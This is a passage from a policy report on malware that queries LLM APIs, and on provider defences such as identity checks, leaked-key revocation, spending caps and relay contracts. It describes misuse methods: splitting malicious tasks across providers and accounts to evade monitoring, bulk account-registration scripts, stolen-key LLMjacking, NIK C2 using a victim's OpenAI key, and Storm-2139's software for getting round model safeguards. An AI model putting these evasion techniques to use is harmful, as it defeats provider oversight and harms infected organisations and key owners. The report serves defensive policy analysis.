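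These error rates also affect whether the law should require providers to detect this malware. Penalising a provider for every malicious key it missed would push it to flag more keys and ban them sooner, and nearly all of the additional bans would fall on innocent customers. A law that treated each flag as knowledge of a crime would be just as hard to defend, since more than 98% of the first set of flags in the example are wrong. It would also give providers a reason not to look. Requiring providers to run reasonable checks, investigate the strongest alarms and measure their errors would avoid both problems. In the example, a provider that did all this would still miss more than a quarter of the malicious keys, so a court or regulator could not infer carelessness from one missed attack.

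### When the attacker uses several providers

The calculation so far assumes that one provider receives all of the malware's requests. CLOSEDQUORUM would divide its requests among up to four companies, because it puts its decisions to a vote among their models. Each company would still receive requests it could recognise, since the program asks every model what to do next. Fetterman notes that the program reduces an attack to a limited set of choices. Repeated requests to choose from the same short list of actions could therefore serve as a signal, though customer-service software and computer games also ask models to choose from lists. Even if a company recognised the malware, it could not tell from its own records whether its model's choice had won the vote.

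A company that recognised the traffic would have limited power to stop the malware. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that the program can continue if one of the services becomes unavailable. It is unknown whether any provider has seen a request from it. As Neely points out, the companies' systems may hold traces of such requests, but Talos's analysis does not establish what each company could see or whether any has detected the program. All the requests can be seen together at the infected computer, where a single unfamiliar program contacting four AI companies in turn would look odd to anyone monitoring the network.

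Attackers could make their traffic harder to recognise by giving each provider a different part of the task. One model would write code to list files, another code to compress them and a third code to upload them, and each company would receive a request that thousands of programmers also make. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes this type of attack, in which the parts are spread over time and across different tools and AI agents so that none of them has the wider context. None of the five malware families is known to work this way, and an attacker who can divide up a task like this may not need much help with it. But a better classifier would not solve the problem, because each request is harmless on its own.

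The same thing can happen at a single provider if the attacker spreads the requests over several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a provider cannot tell from request logs alone whether separate accounts are pooling their answers. It needs something else, such as a reliable way to tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

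## Verifying who the customer is

An attacker who spreads requests over several accounts is hard to spot from request logs, but a provider that knew which person or company held each account could link the accounts. Know your customer (KYC) refers to rules or practices that make a business verify its customers' identities before or while serving them. Banks have done this for decades, and most proposals for verifying AI companies' customers borrow from banking.

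### How a bank does it

When a furniture importer applies for an account at an American bank, the bank first establishes who the customer is. It collects the company's name, address and tax number, identifies the people who own or control it, and checks the details against documents such as passports or against independent records. It also screens the names against sanctions lists.

The bank then assesses how risky the customer is. It asks what the company does and what payments it expects to make, to learn what activity is normal for the account. An importer that pays four factories in Vietnam every month is easy to understand. If the company handled large amounts of cash, the bank would ask where the money came from and review the account more often. Banks call this enhanced due diligence.

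Once the account is open, the bank watches it. If the importer starts to receive dozens of small deposits and sends the total abroad the same day, software flags the change and an employee looks into it. If the employee still suspects a crime, US law requires the bank to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The bank does not have to prove anything, and it may not tell the customer about the report. The law also protects the bank and its staff from lawsuits over the report through a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a business from liability if it meets stated conditions. Without it, a bank would have a good reason not to report a customer who might turn out to be innocent and sue.

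Identification carries over to model access with little change, since an AI company can ask for a passport as easily as a bank can. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton matches Anthropic's checks on security professionals to bank know-your-customer (KYC) checks point by point. He likens blocking suspicious commands to a bank's monitoring for unusual activity, but this comparison is loose. A bank compares a customer's activity with what it expects from that customer, whereas a classifier that blocks a request for ransomware would block it from almost anyone.

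Providers could come closer to what banks do by asking each new customer what a key is for. They could then compare account-level signals with the customer's own description as well as with what other customers do. If a translation agency had said that its software translates contracts for clients in Spain, a run of requests from Ukraine for Windows commands would stand out. An attacker could lie, but would have to describe a business that explains the malware's requests. Claiming to make backup software might work.

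Reporting carries over least well. US law places no equivalent duty on model providers, and the banks' safe harbour does not cover them. Providers also have less evidence than banks, which can see the money move. Hugging Face could see only that someone had requested some Windows commands.

### Identity checks at OpenAI

OpenAI began checking the identity of some API customers in April 2025. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported that, under the original terms, an organisation needed a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" and pointed out that criminals can hijack a legitimate user's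 credentials.

The terms have since become stricter. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer may have to show an original passport, driving licence or similar document, and sometimes take a selfie for comparison. A company may have to supply its legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents and a description of how it intends to use the service. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation. But OpenAI requires verification only for certain products, features and models, so attackers who don't need those may never have to verify who they are. A customer who fails verification keeps whatever access they already had.

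In February 2026 OpenAI added a programme for people who do security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which might come from the code's owner or from someone who plans to attack it. Safeguards that stop the attacker also hinder the owner, so OpenAI wanted to find out who was asking and relax the safeguards for people it trusted. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. At that time OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

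The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that Daybreak gained two levels of access in August. Daybreak Blue accepts individuals and organisations, and makes some models less likely to refuse work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations. It relaxes the safeguards on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives access to models OpenAI built for security testing. At both levels, OpenAI keeps some safeguards and forbids customers to resell access or build it into products for others.

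Persona, an identity-verification company, checks each individual applicant's government ID, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Applicants also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy off it. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave 1 September 2026 as the date from which existing members would need a key, while a newer OpenAI help page gives 1 October. The ID check connects an account to a real person, and the key makes it harder for anyone else to log in as that person.

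Organisations apply separately and sign a contract. They vouch for the information they have given, agree not to share their credentials with outsiders, and promise to notify OpenAI immediately if they suspect unauthorised use. If someone misuses the credentials and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer pays, without the usual limits on its liability. The customer therefore has a duty to report suspicions to the provider, whereas in banking the bank has a duty to report them to the government.

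### Identity checks at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic has a similar pair of checks. *Identity verification on Claude* describes the general one, which Anthropic is introducing "for a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. Individuals show a physical ID and may have to take a selfie, and organisations also give their registration number. Persona runs this check too.

The other is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for security professionals, mentioned earlier, which has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test a system's defences. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to show a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference.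 Specialized Access is for tests of systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team Access decisions currently take longer.

The programme also covers people who use Claude through another company's cloud. Customers of Google Cloud or Microsoft must link their cloud account to an Anthropic account before applying, and on one of Google's platforms they must also agree to share data with Anthropic. This partly solves the problem that a model's developer may know little about customers who pay a cloud company, but only for customers who want the extra access.

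Anthropic also excludes some customers because of who owns them. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from countries where it does not offer its services, including China, had continued to use them through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic now bars companies that are more than 50% owned from such regions, wherever they are incorporated, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. An employee's passport does not show who owns the company, so to enforce this rule Anthropic has to look into a customer's ownership, as a bank does.

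Other companies can at least connect requests to accounts. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes how Amazon's Bedrock service identifies each customer and can log its activity. Google's cloud platform has similar logs, but customers have to turn on the most detailed ones. The survey distinguishes this from full regulatory know-your-customer (KYC) checks, since the logs can show which account sent a request but don't prove who opened the account.

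| Provider and check | Who faces it | What the customer supplies | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, organisation verification | API customers who want certain models or features | Physical ID, sometimes a selfie; business records | Those models or features |
| OpenAI, Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber) | Security professionals | ID and hardware key for individuals; business details and a contract for organisations | Fewer refusals; specialised models for some organisations |
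| Anthropic, identity verification | Customers in a few situations | Physical ID, sometimes a selfie; business registration number | Certain capabilities |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals | The same, plus evidence of security work for higher tiers | Fewer refusals and blocks |
| Google | No comparable programme known | Account login | – |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Hugging Face | No comparable programme known | – | – |

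The companies in the last two rows may still ask for documents. China, for instance, requires many online services to register their users' real identities, often through a mobile phone number. It is unclear how much this helps identify foreign customers of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's APIs.

### Proposals to make checks compulsory

The most detailed official proposal is the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft US rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The Department warned that foreign attackers rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to new ones, sometimes through foreign resellers that don't record who their customers are. Attackers could use disposable accounts with a model provider in the same way.

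The draft would require each company to run a customer identification programme, which Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* compares to the ones banks run. The company would collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the network addresses used to manage the account. It would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controls a customer or owns at least 25% of it. It would not have to verify Americans' details, so an attacker who convincingly posed as an American might escape the check. The Department decided against requiring national identification numbers because it thought this would be unduly burdensome.

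Companies would have to plan for customers whose identity they cannot verify. They could refuse the account, monitor it more closely while they tried again, or eventually close it. They would also need a way to put things right for legitimate customers who failed verification, and for people whose details someone else had used. Foreign resellers would have to run similar verification programmes, and an American company that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

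The duty to report would be weaker than a bank's, because a company would have no general duty to report each suspicious customer. The Department only asked for comments on whether companies should submit "red flags", meaning signs of possible malicious activity. Each year a company would describe its programme to the Department and account for the foreign customers it had not yet verified. It would also report foreign customers who used its computers to train large AI models that could help in cyberattacks.

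The draft is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows civil fines of up to $250,000 (a figure that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A deliberate violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the Secretary of Commerce could also grant exemptions and restrict customers from particular countries. A company could in effect choose to monitor customers' activity instead of verifying their identities, by earning an exemption for an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. The programme would need trained staff, supervision of resellers and a suitable response to each red flag. It would help if the company also cooperated with the police and shared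 its findings with others.

Even if it took effect, the rule would probably not cover an ordinary model API. It would apply to services on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who sends a prompt to Gemini is using software that Google chose. But the definition is broad enough to include some services that few people would think of as renting a computer, such as domain name resolution, so a lawyer might argue that it includes model APIs too. The rule would more clearly apply if an attacker rented a server to run an open-weight model.

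The rule has not taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as proposed, and no final version is known. The rule drew on two executive orders. According to a presidential notice on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, President Trump revoked one of them in January 2025, which was the basis for the reports on AI training and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The notice still lists the other, a 2021 order behind the basic identity checks, so the Department could presumably revive that part.

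Academic proposals mostly concern computing power too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring customers who want enough computing power to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to prove their identity, document the project and confirm that it meets safety rules. Cloud companies would log each customer's use under that identity, check the name against international watchlists, and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. These checks would not affect LLM-querying malware, because it does not train a model.

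*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, is more relevant because it concerns access to models. It suggests that developers vet people who want a model with dual-use capabilities, which could serve attack or defence, by checking a government ID and reviewing the intended use. Developers could penalise users who tried to evade monitoring or let others use their account. Each company would set these rules itself, with no duty to report to the state and no fine.

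Heavy use is another possible trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a plan by the chip company Nvidia to apply KYC screening to users "with high output needs". The reviewers gave Nvidia's framework zero for evidence that its containment measures would be sufficient. A volume threshold would also be a poor way to find a program like PROMPTSTEAL, which needs only a few lines of text for each victim.

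Two recent bills in the US Congress would collect information about AI developers but would not help a provider work out who had opened an API account. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a public register of large developers, who would have to disclose their owners and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the summary in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes another bill that would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency access to test them. A developer that refused could be fined at least $100,000 a day.

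### Accounts registered by machine

Without an identity check, an attacker can open accounts faster than a provider can investigate them. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked group that tried to use a publicly available script for registering premium AI accounts and immediately cancelling them. The script is supposed to handle the whole process, including CAPTCHAs and text-message confirmation codes. Other tools collect the free credit that providers give new customers, or disguise the browser so that a hundred accounts do not appear to come from one machine.

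These tools make a ban much less effective because the attacker can move to the next account. Malware that can receive a new key from the attacker's server, as PROMPTSPY can, would continue with little interruption. The tools also keep each account's traffic low and its history short, which weakens most account-level signals.

Identity checks would help here. Under OpenAI's original rule, one person's ID could verify four or five organisations a year; under the current rule, it can verify one account in total. An attacker who wanted a hundred verified accounts would now need a hundred people's documents, and in many cases their faces. Criminals can buy such accounts, just as they pay people to open bank accounts for them, but this costs more than creating accounts with a script and involves more people who might talk to the police. Some commenters on an early version of the Commerce Department's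 plan argued that attackers are savvy enough to avoid identity verification. That is probably true of the best attackers, but the checks would still be of some use against the rest.

The checks would also make a captured key more useful. When researchers find a hard-coded key in malware and report it, the provider can look up the account. If it has verified the customer, it may have a name and address to give to the police. This could deter someone like the developer of HONESTCUE, who probably works alone or in a small group. It would matter less to APT28, whose members work for the Russian state and are unlikely to face arrest at home. A stolen key would still pass any identity check, because it belongs to a legitimate customer.

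### Why checks on the strongest models miss this malware

OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their strictest checks for people who want to use their most capable models for risky security work. These checks make sense for preventing someone from using such a model to find unknown vulnerabilities or to run an attack with little human help, but malware that queries an LLM often uses it for much simpler tasks.

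According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, PROMPTSPY sent its requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model Google designed to be fast and cheap. The model was apparently good enough to work out where to tap on a phone's screen. The commands PROMPTSTEAL requested and the short downloader HONESTCUE requested were also simple to write. None of these programs needed the reduced safeguards that verification unlocks, so their developers would have had no reason to apply for it.

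A provider could instead verify everyone who wants an API key, whatever the model. This would catch more attackers, but many honest customers would also have to go through the process. Suppose a provider had 10 million customers and 1% of the honest ones failed because of an expired document, a blurred photo or a technical fault. It would turn away about 100,000 honest customers to hinder perhaps a few hundred attackers, some of whom would still get through.

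A cheaper approach is to ask for identification only when an account's behaviour looks suspicious, just as a bank asks more questions of a risky customer. In the invented example above, the first check flagged about 10,000 of 10 million keys. If the provider asked only those customers for identification, the other 99.9% would notice nothing. The developer of the plant app would show a passport and carry on, while an attacker with a disposable account would probably abandon it.

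The provider would have to be careful about what it concluded from an identity check. Some honest customers would leave when asked for one, because they dislike handing over a passport or come from a country whose documents the provider does not accept. A customer who passes may still have malware using the account if someone has stolen the API key. The check can therefore reduce the number of accounts that need human review, but it cannot clear an account whose traffic still looks wrong.

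### Whom the checks exclude

Identity checks are hardest on innocent people who lack the right document. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and territories, and does not offer Daybreak in every region. An honest student in an unsupported country may be unable to verify her identity, while a state hacking group can recruit someone elsewhere or use a false identity. Anthropic's ownership rule similarly excludes every company with majority owners in an unsupported region, including the many with no connection to hacking.

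Some of the people whom providers exclude will look for another way to get access, presumably through relays, which already serve people whose governments censor the internet. A programmer who might have had her own account, with a history and a payment record, would then be hidden among a relay's other users, as would any malware that used the same relay.

Mistakes also matter more when nobody can correct them. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification result or explain it. OpenAI has admitted that it removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of its own technical error, and it told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes losing access this way after more than a month of membership and then failing the new check. According to the post, OpenAI's staff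 confirmed the error but said they could not restore the earlier result. The user could still use OpenAI's ordinary models, so the loss was limited. If the same check had controlled all API access, a mistake like this could have shut down a business.

Heavy penalties would probably make exclusion worse. Banks that fear fines sometimes close the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities that work in war zones, because checking them properly costs more than they bring in. A model provider that earns a few dollars a month from a small developer abroad would have even less reason to work through a difficult case. If governments require identity checks, they should also require a right of appeal to a human. The Commerce Department at least recognised in its draft that some form of redress was needed.

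### When only some providers check

All banks in a country follow much the same KYC rules, so a criminal cannot avoid them by switching banks. Model providers have no common rule, so malware authors can choose whichever company checks least. CLOSEDQUORUM can already keep running without one of its providers, and moving a simpler program to another provider may take only a new address, a new key and a few small changes.

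One provider's identity checks may therefore protect its own reputation more than they protect victims. National rules have the same weakness. Some commenters warned the Commerce Department that restricting particular foreign customers would send them to companies in other countries. When OpenAI launched its programme, it expected that many providers would soon offer models with strong cyber capabilities, some of them open-weight.

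Malware that switches to an obscure AI provider is easier to detect, because a ministry computer that suddenly contacts such a service stands out more than one that contacts Google. The ministry can also block a service that none of its staff use. If the most widely used providers all made disposable accounts hard to get, malware authors would have to use either a less familiar service or a stolen key, and many would probably choose the stolen key.

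## Protecting customers whose keys are stolen or shared

Malware that uses a stolen API key harms both the organisation whose computer it infects and the customer who owns the key. The customer pays for the malware's requests, appears in the provider's logs as their sender, and may lose the service if the provider closes the account. Google thinks the access tokens in PROMPTSTEAL were probably stolen, so some Hugging Face customers may have been in this position in 2025 without knowing it.

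### When the victim's own key pays for the attack

NIK C2, which Cisco Talos described on 29 October 2026, can make one organisation the victim of both a break-in and the misuse of its API key. It is a toolkit for controlling hacked Windows computers, with a program that runs on the victim's machine and a panel where the attacker types instructions. According to Raghuprasad, the program steals passwords, records keystrokes and can lock the screen with a ransom demand. It also has a built-in client for OpenAI's API. The attacker writes a prompt, and the program sends it to OpenAI from the victim's machine, waits up to 60 seconds for the reply, and returns the reply to the attacker in encrypted form. This lets the attacker have a model analyse stolen data during the break-in rather than afterwards.

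NIK C2 is a borderline case of LLM-querying malware because a person writes the prompts and reads the replies. The provider still faces much the same problem, since the requests come from an infected machine without its owner's knowledge.

The attacker can supply an API key with the prompt. If he does not, Mascellino reports, the program looks for one in an environment variable, a named setting that programs on the computer can read. Many developers keep their OpenAI key there. Talos considers this fallback deliberate. When the program uses the victim's key, OpenAI charges the victim, and its logs show that key and nothing that points to the attacker. A company investigating an unexpected bill would find its own key in use from its own office, and might well suspect an employee.

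OpenAI would have trouble noticing this, because the origin and volume of the requests may look normal, and there is no stored prompt to match when the attacker can write a new one each time. The content might reveal the attack, for example if a prompt asked the model to pick out bank logins from a page of keystrokes. The label that most programs attach to their requests to identify themselves might also differ from the one on the customer's normal traffic, though malware can copy any label.

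The company's own network staff have a better chance, because the program also has to stay in contact with the attacker's server. If its main connection fails, it checks for commands four times a second. Talos found three versions of the program and an active server, and concluded with moderate confidence that NIK C2 is fully functional and more than a proof of concept. The active server is good evidence that someone is running the toolkit, but it gives little idea of how many machines are infected.

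### The trade in stolen access

Most thieves who take an API key want cheap access to models and aren't interested in the owner's computers. Using a stolen key or account to run models at the owner's expense is called LLMjacking. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024 and compares them to cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

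Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports the largest published losses, drawing on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) adds that one attacker made more than 500,000 API calls in under eight hours. In several incidents, the victim had never used the models, and the attackers broke into its cloud account and switched them on.

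These are probably close to the worst cases, since few companies would hire Mandiant over a small bill. But stealing keys and reselling access is clearly a business. Some criminals specialise in stealing keys, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", relays that pool stolen keys and resell access. One such service charged its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs, more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions would have brought in.

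There seem to be many potential victims. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy AI servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, though that figure measures attackers' interest, not their success. In October 2026, someone slipped password-stealing code into LiteLLM, the gateway software mentioned earlier. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of releasing the code, the thief was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach.

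An attacker can use a stolen key for weeks, even when it belongs to an organisation that knows AI well. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had an API key stolen in March 2026 (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running AI agents on a rented server that was supposed to require a Google login. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had built with AI, silently turned the login off and left the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

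METR did not notice the theft sooner because its staff were used to very heavy usage and meaningless error messages. It also had no bill to alert it, since the model's developer had provided the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* therefore treats the $600,000 as the commercial value of the credits, not as METR's loss. METR could not have capped the damage in advance because keys of that kind did not support spending limits at the time.

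Criminals also use stolen keys to attack others at the key owners' expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-50014, a group of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys developers had left in them. In several break-ins, the group stole a target's AI keys from the target's software suppliers. It used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. A customer whose key is stolen from a supplier may not have been careless with it.

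*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums also runs on stolen keys. Such tools send far more requests than the known families of LLM-querying malware would. Suppose a malware author infected 10,000 machines, and each sent ten short requests a day at a hundredth of a cent per request. The key's owner would pay $10 a day. A business that spends thousands of dollars a month on a model might never notice, so checks for large bills will catch LLMjacking much more often than malware.

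### What providers can do, and what it costs customers

**Finding leaked keys.** Criminals search public code and apps for keys, and providers can search the same places first. GitHub, the largest host of public code, runs a scanning service that notifies companies when it finds their customers' keys. According to its help pages, Anthropic deactivates Claude keys found this way. OpenAI warns customers that it may disable leaked keys.

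Google was slower, partly because its older keys were not meant to be secret. Developers had long put them in web pages to display things like Google Maps. Truffle Security's *Google API keys weren't secrets, but then Gemini changed the rules* explains that some of those keys could also run Gemini once a developer switched it on in the same project. When Truffle, a security company, reported this in November 2025, Google at first replied that the behaviour was intended. Within three weeks it had accepted a list of 2,863 exposed keys, begun blocking them from Gemini, and confirmed it had a system for finding more.

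A leaked key needs to be revoked quickly, because deleting it from a web page does not help if someone has already copied it. According to Martin, LiteLLM accidentally published a key in May 2026 and removed the file when it noticed, but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to take over the company's code. Downloads of the infected version reached about 49,000.

Revoking a key can also harm the customer and the people who use their app. If the developer of the plant-identification app had built one key into every copy, revoking that key would break the app for everyone until they installed an update. In *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a Gemini customer complained that he could no longer create the type of key his app needed, on the day he had arranged for people to test it. This may have been part of Google's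 general move to a new type of key, but either way his app lacked the key it needed. A provider can reduce the disruption by letting the customer create a replacement before the old key stops working, unless the thief is running up charges too fast to wait.

It also helps if providers revoke only the key and leave the rest of the account open. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google's anti-hijacking system mistakenly suspended a developer's entire Google account in November 2026. Google said the suspension had nothing to do with AI use, and that misuse of Gemini disables only that service, after a warning. Developers were still alarmed because many use the same account for Gemini and email.

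**Limiting what a key can do.** A customer who needs only one model can restrict a key to that model, so that a thief cannot use it for more expensive ones. Customers can also tie a key to particular network addresses. If the translation agency's key worked only from the agency's server, malware on a ministry's computer could not use it. But address restrictions are impractical for a phone app, whose users could be anywhere, and they would not have stopped NIK C2, which sends its requests from the key owner's machine.

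Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If each one expired after an hour, malware with a stolen credential hard-coded into it would soon stop getting answers. Malware that can receive a new key from the attacker's server, as PROMPTSPY can, would need the attacker to keep supplying fresh ones. Short-lived credentials also require extra programming, because the customer's software has to keep obtaining new ones, and small developers often choose a permanent key to avoid that work. They do little against an attacker who controls the whole cloud account and can create his own credentials. Sugue describes one such attacker, who created and deleted temporary accounts to avoid controls while watching the victim's billing page to see how much he had spent.

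**Capping the bill.** A spending cap is the simplest defence against LLMjacking, and it works even if nobody notices the theft. But a cap high enough for every customer is too high to protect small customers. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a software business that normally spent $180 a month on Gemini and was charged over $82,000 in 48 hours.

Google has since introduced default monthly caps. Under Google's *Billing*, a customer's cap starts at $250, then rises to $2,000 after the customer has paid $100 and to at least $20,000 after they have paid $1,000, subject to short waiting periods. A business that spends $180 a month would pass $1,000 within six months, and its cap would then be more than a hundred times its normal bill.

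Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* presents the automatic increases as a benefit. They do help a growing business, but a thief's spending can trigger them too, because Google may charge the customer when the account reaches its cap, and a successful payment counts towards the next tier. This seems to have happened to Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant who had set a budget of 10 Australian dollars (about $7). Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker found a service he had published months earlier and forgotten, and sent 60,000 requests through it overnight. The cap on his account rose automatically during the abuse. His budget did not stop the spending because a Google Cloud budget normally only sends a warning.

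Google warns that its billing figures can also lag by about ten minutes, but this delay matters much less than the size of the cap. At the rate of the $82,000 theft, ten minutes would have cost the business less than $300.

Caps can hurt honest customers by cutting off a product that suddenly becomes popular. When a Gemini account reaches its tier limit, Google pauses the service for all of the customer's projects until the start of the next month, so a thief who uses up the allowance on the 3rd could leave a business without its model for four weeks. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, a post on Google's developer forum, asks why Google can't "just charge us and let us pay". Large customers with steady revenue may reasonably prefer that, and they could opt out of a low cap. Small customers are more likely to keep the default.

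Alerts barely inconvenience honest customers, but they only work if someone reads them. Davies was asleep, and METR's staff had learned to ignore a lot of warnings. A provider could instead pause a key whose spending reached, say, ten times its usual daily level and ask the customer to confirm. That would occasionally interrupt a successful launch. For cloud accounts, an even better signal is a company suddenly activating models it has never used, which Google's analysts advise organisations to treat as a critical security incident. A cloud company could ask an administrator to confirm the change with a second login factor, which would take about a minute.

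### What is switched on by default

Google has published enough about Gemini to show which of these protections a new customer gets without asking.

| Protection on the Gemini API | On by default? |
|---|---|
| Blocking of leaked keys | Yes, with the new type of key |
| Restriction of a key to Gemini | Yes, for keys made in Google AI Studio |
| Restriction to particular apps or addresses | No |
| Monthly cap set by Google | Yes, except for customers who pay by invoice |
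| Lower monthly cap for one project | No |
| Payment in advance | Yes, for most new customers |
| Limit on automatic top-ups | No |

Most of these defaults are new. Google stopped accepting Gemini requests from unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026 and, according to Truffle Security, planned to drop the old type of key entirely by September. Prepayment may be the most useful default, since a thief can spend only what the customer has paid. But Google recommends automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, and a customer who turns them on without setting a monthly limit loses much of the protection.

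OpenAI and Anthropic also sell API credit in advance to most small customers and set monthly limits that rise with a customer's history. These systems don't always cover customers with special arrangements, such as METR with its free credits. Such customers also tend to have the highest usage, so their keys are worth the most to a thief.

### Resellers and shared accounts

Revoking a key does more harm when it belongs to a reseller or aggregator, whose users all share its account. If one of a reseller's 5,000 users runs malware, revoking the reseller's key would stop the malware but also cut off 4,999 innocent users.

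A provider can avoid that choice through its contract with the relay. The most useful term would require the relay to send a consistent identifier for each user with every request. OpenAI's API already has an optional field for this, and the identifier can be a scrambled code that does not reveal the user's name. The provider could then ask the relay to block one user and leave the others alone. The contract could also forbid further resale and require the relay to know who its paying users are, keep their network addresses for a month, and answer abuse reports within a day.

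Some relays would have good reasons to refuse. A service for people whose government censors the internet puts them at risk if it keeps their addresses, and a small gateway may have no one to answer reports at night. A dishonest relay could accept the terms and then invent the identifiers. The provider could test for this by opening an account with the relay and checking whether its own requests arrive with the same identifier each time.

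LLM Mixers run on other people's keys, so their operators sign no such contract. But a mixer may use the keys of many unrelated customers from a few addresses, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern left by malware with a hard-coded key. A provider that found a dentist, a bank and a university all sending requests from the same rented server could be fairly sure that something was wrong and could warn all three. A mixer can hide this pattern by spreading its traffic over more servers.

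### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over such a service. It had noticed in July that someone was using stolen customer keys to generate forbidden images through its Azure OpenAI service. The network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had collected customers' credentials from public sources, built software that got round the model's safeguards, and sold access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

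The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the service and set its members against one another, and that some of them wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025 Microsoft amended the complaint to name four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, whose names it withheld to protect possible criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries. No resulting arrests or payments to the customers are publicly known.

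The lawsuit led to a court order that took away the website through which the group operated and helped Microsoft find out who was behind it, which revoking keys could not have done. Such an order would also cut off malware that sent its requests through a relay of this kind. But Microsoft filed its complaint about five months after its discovery, far too late to protect a customer losing $100,000 a day. The defendants' locations also make it doubtful that anyone will recover much money from them, so the customer or the provider will usually bear the loss.

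### Who should pay

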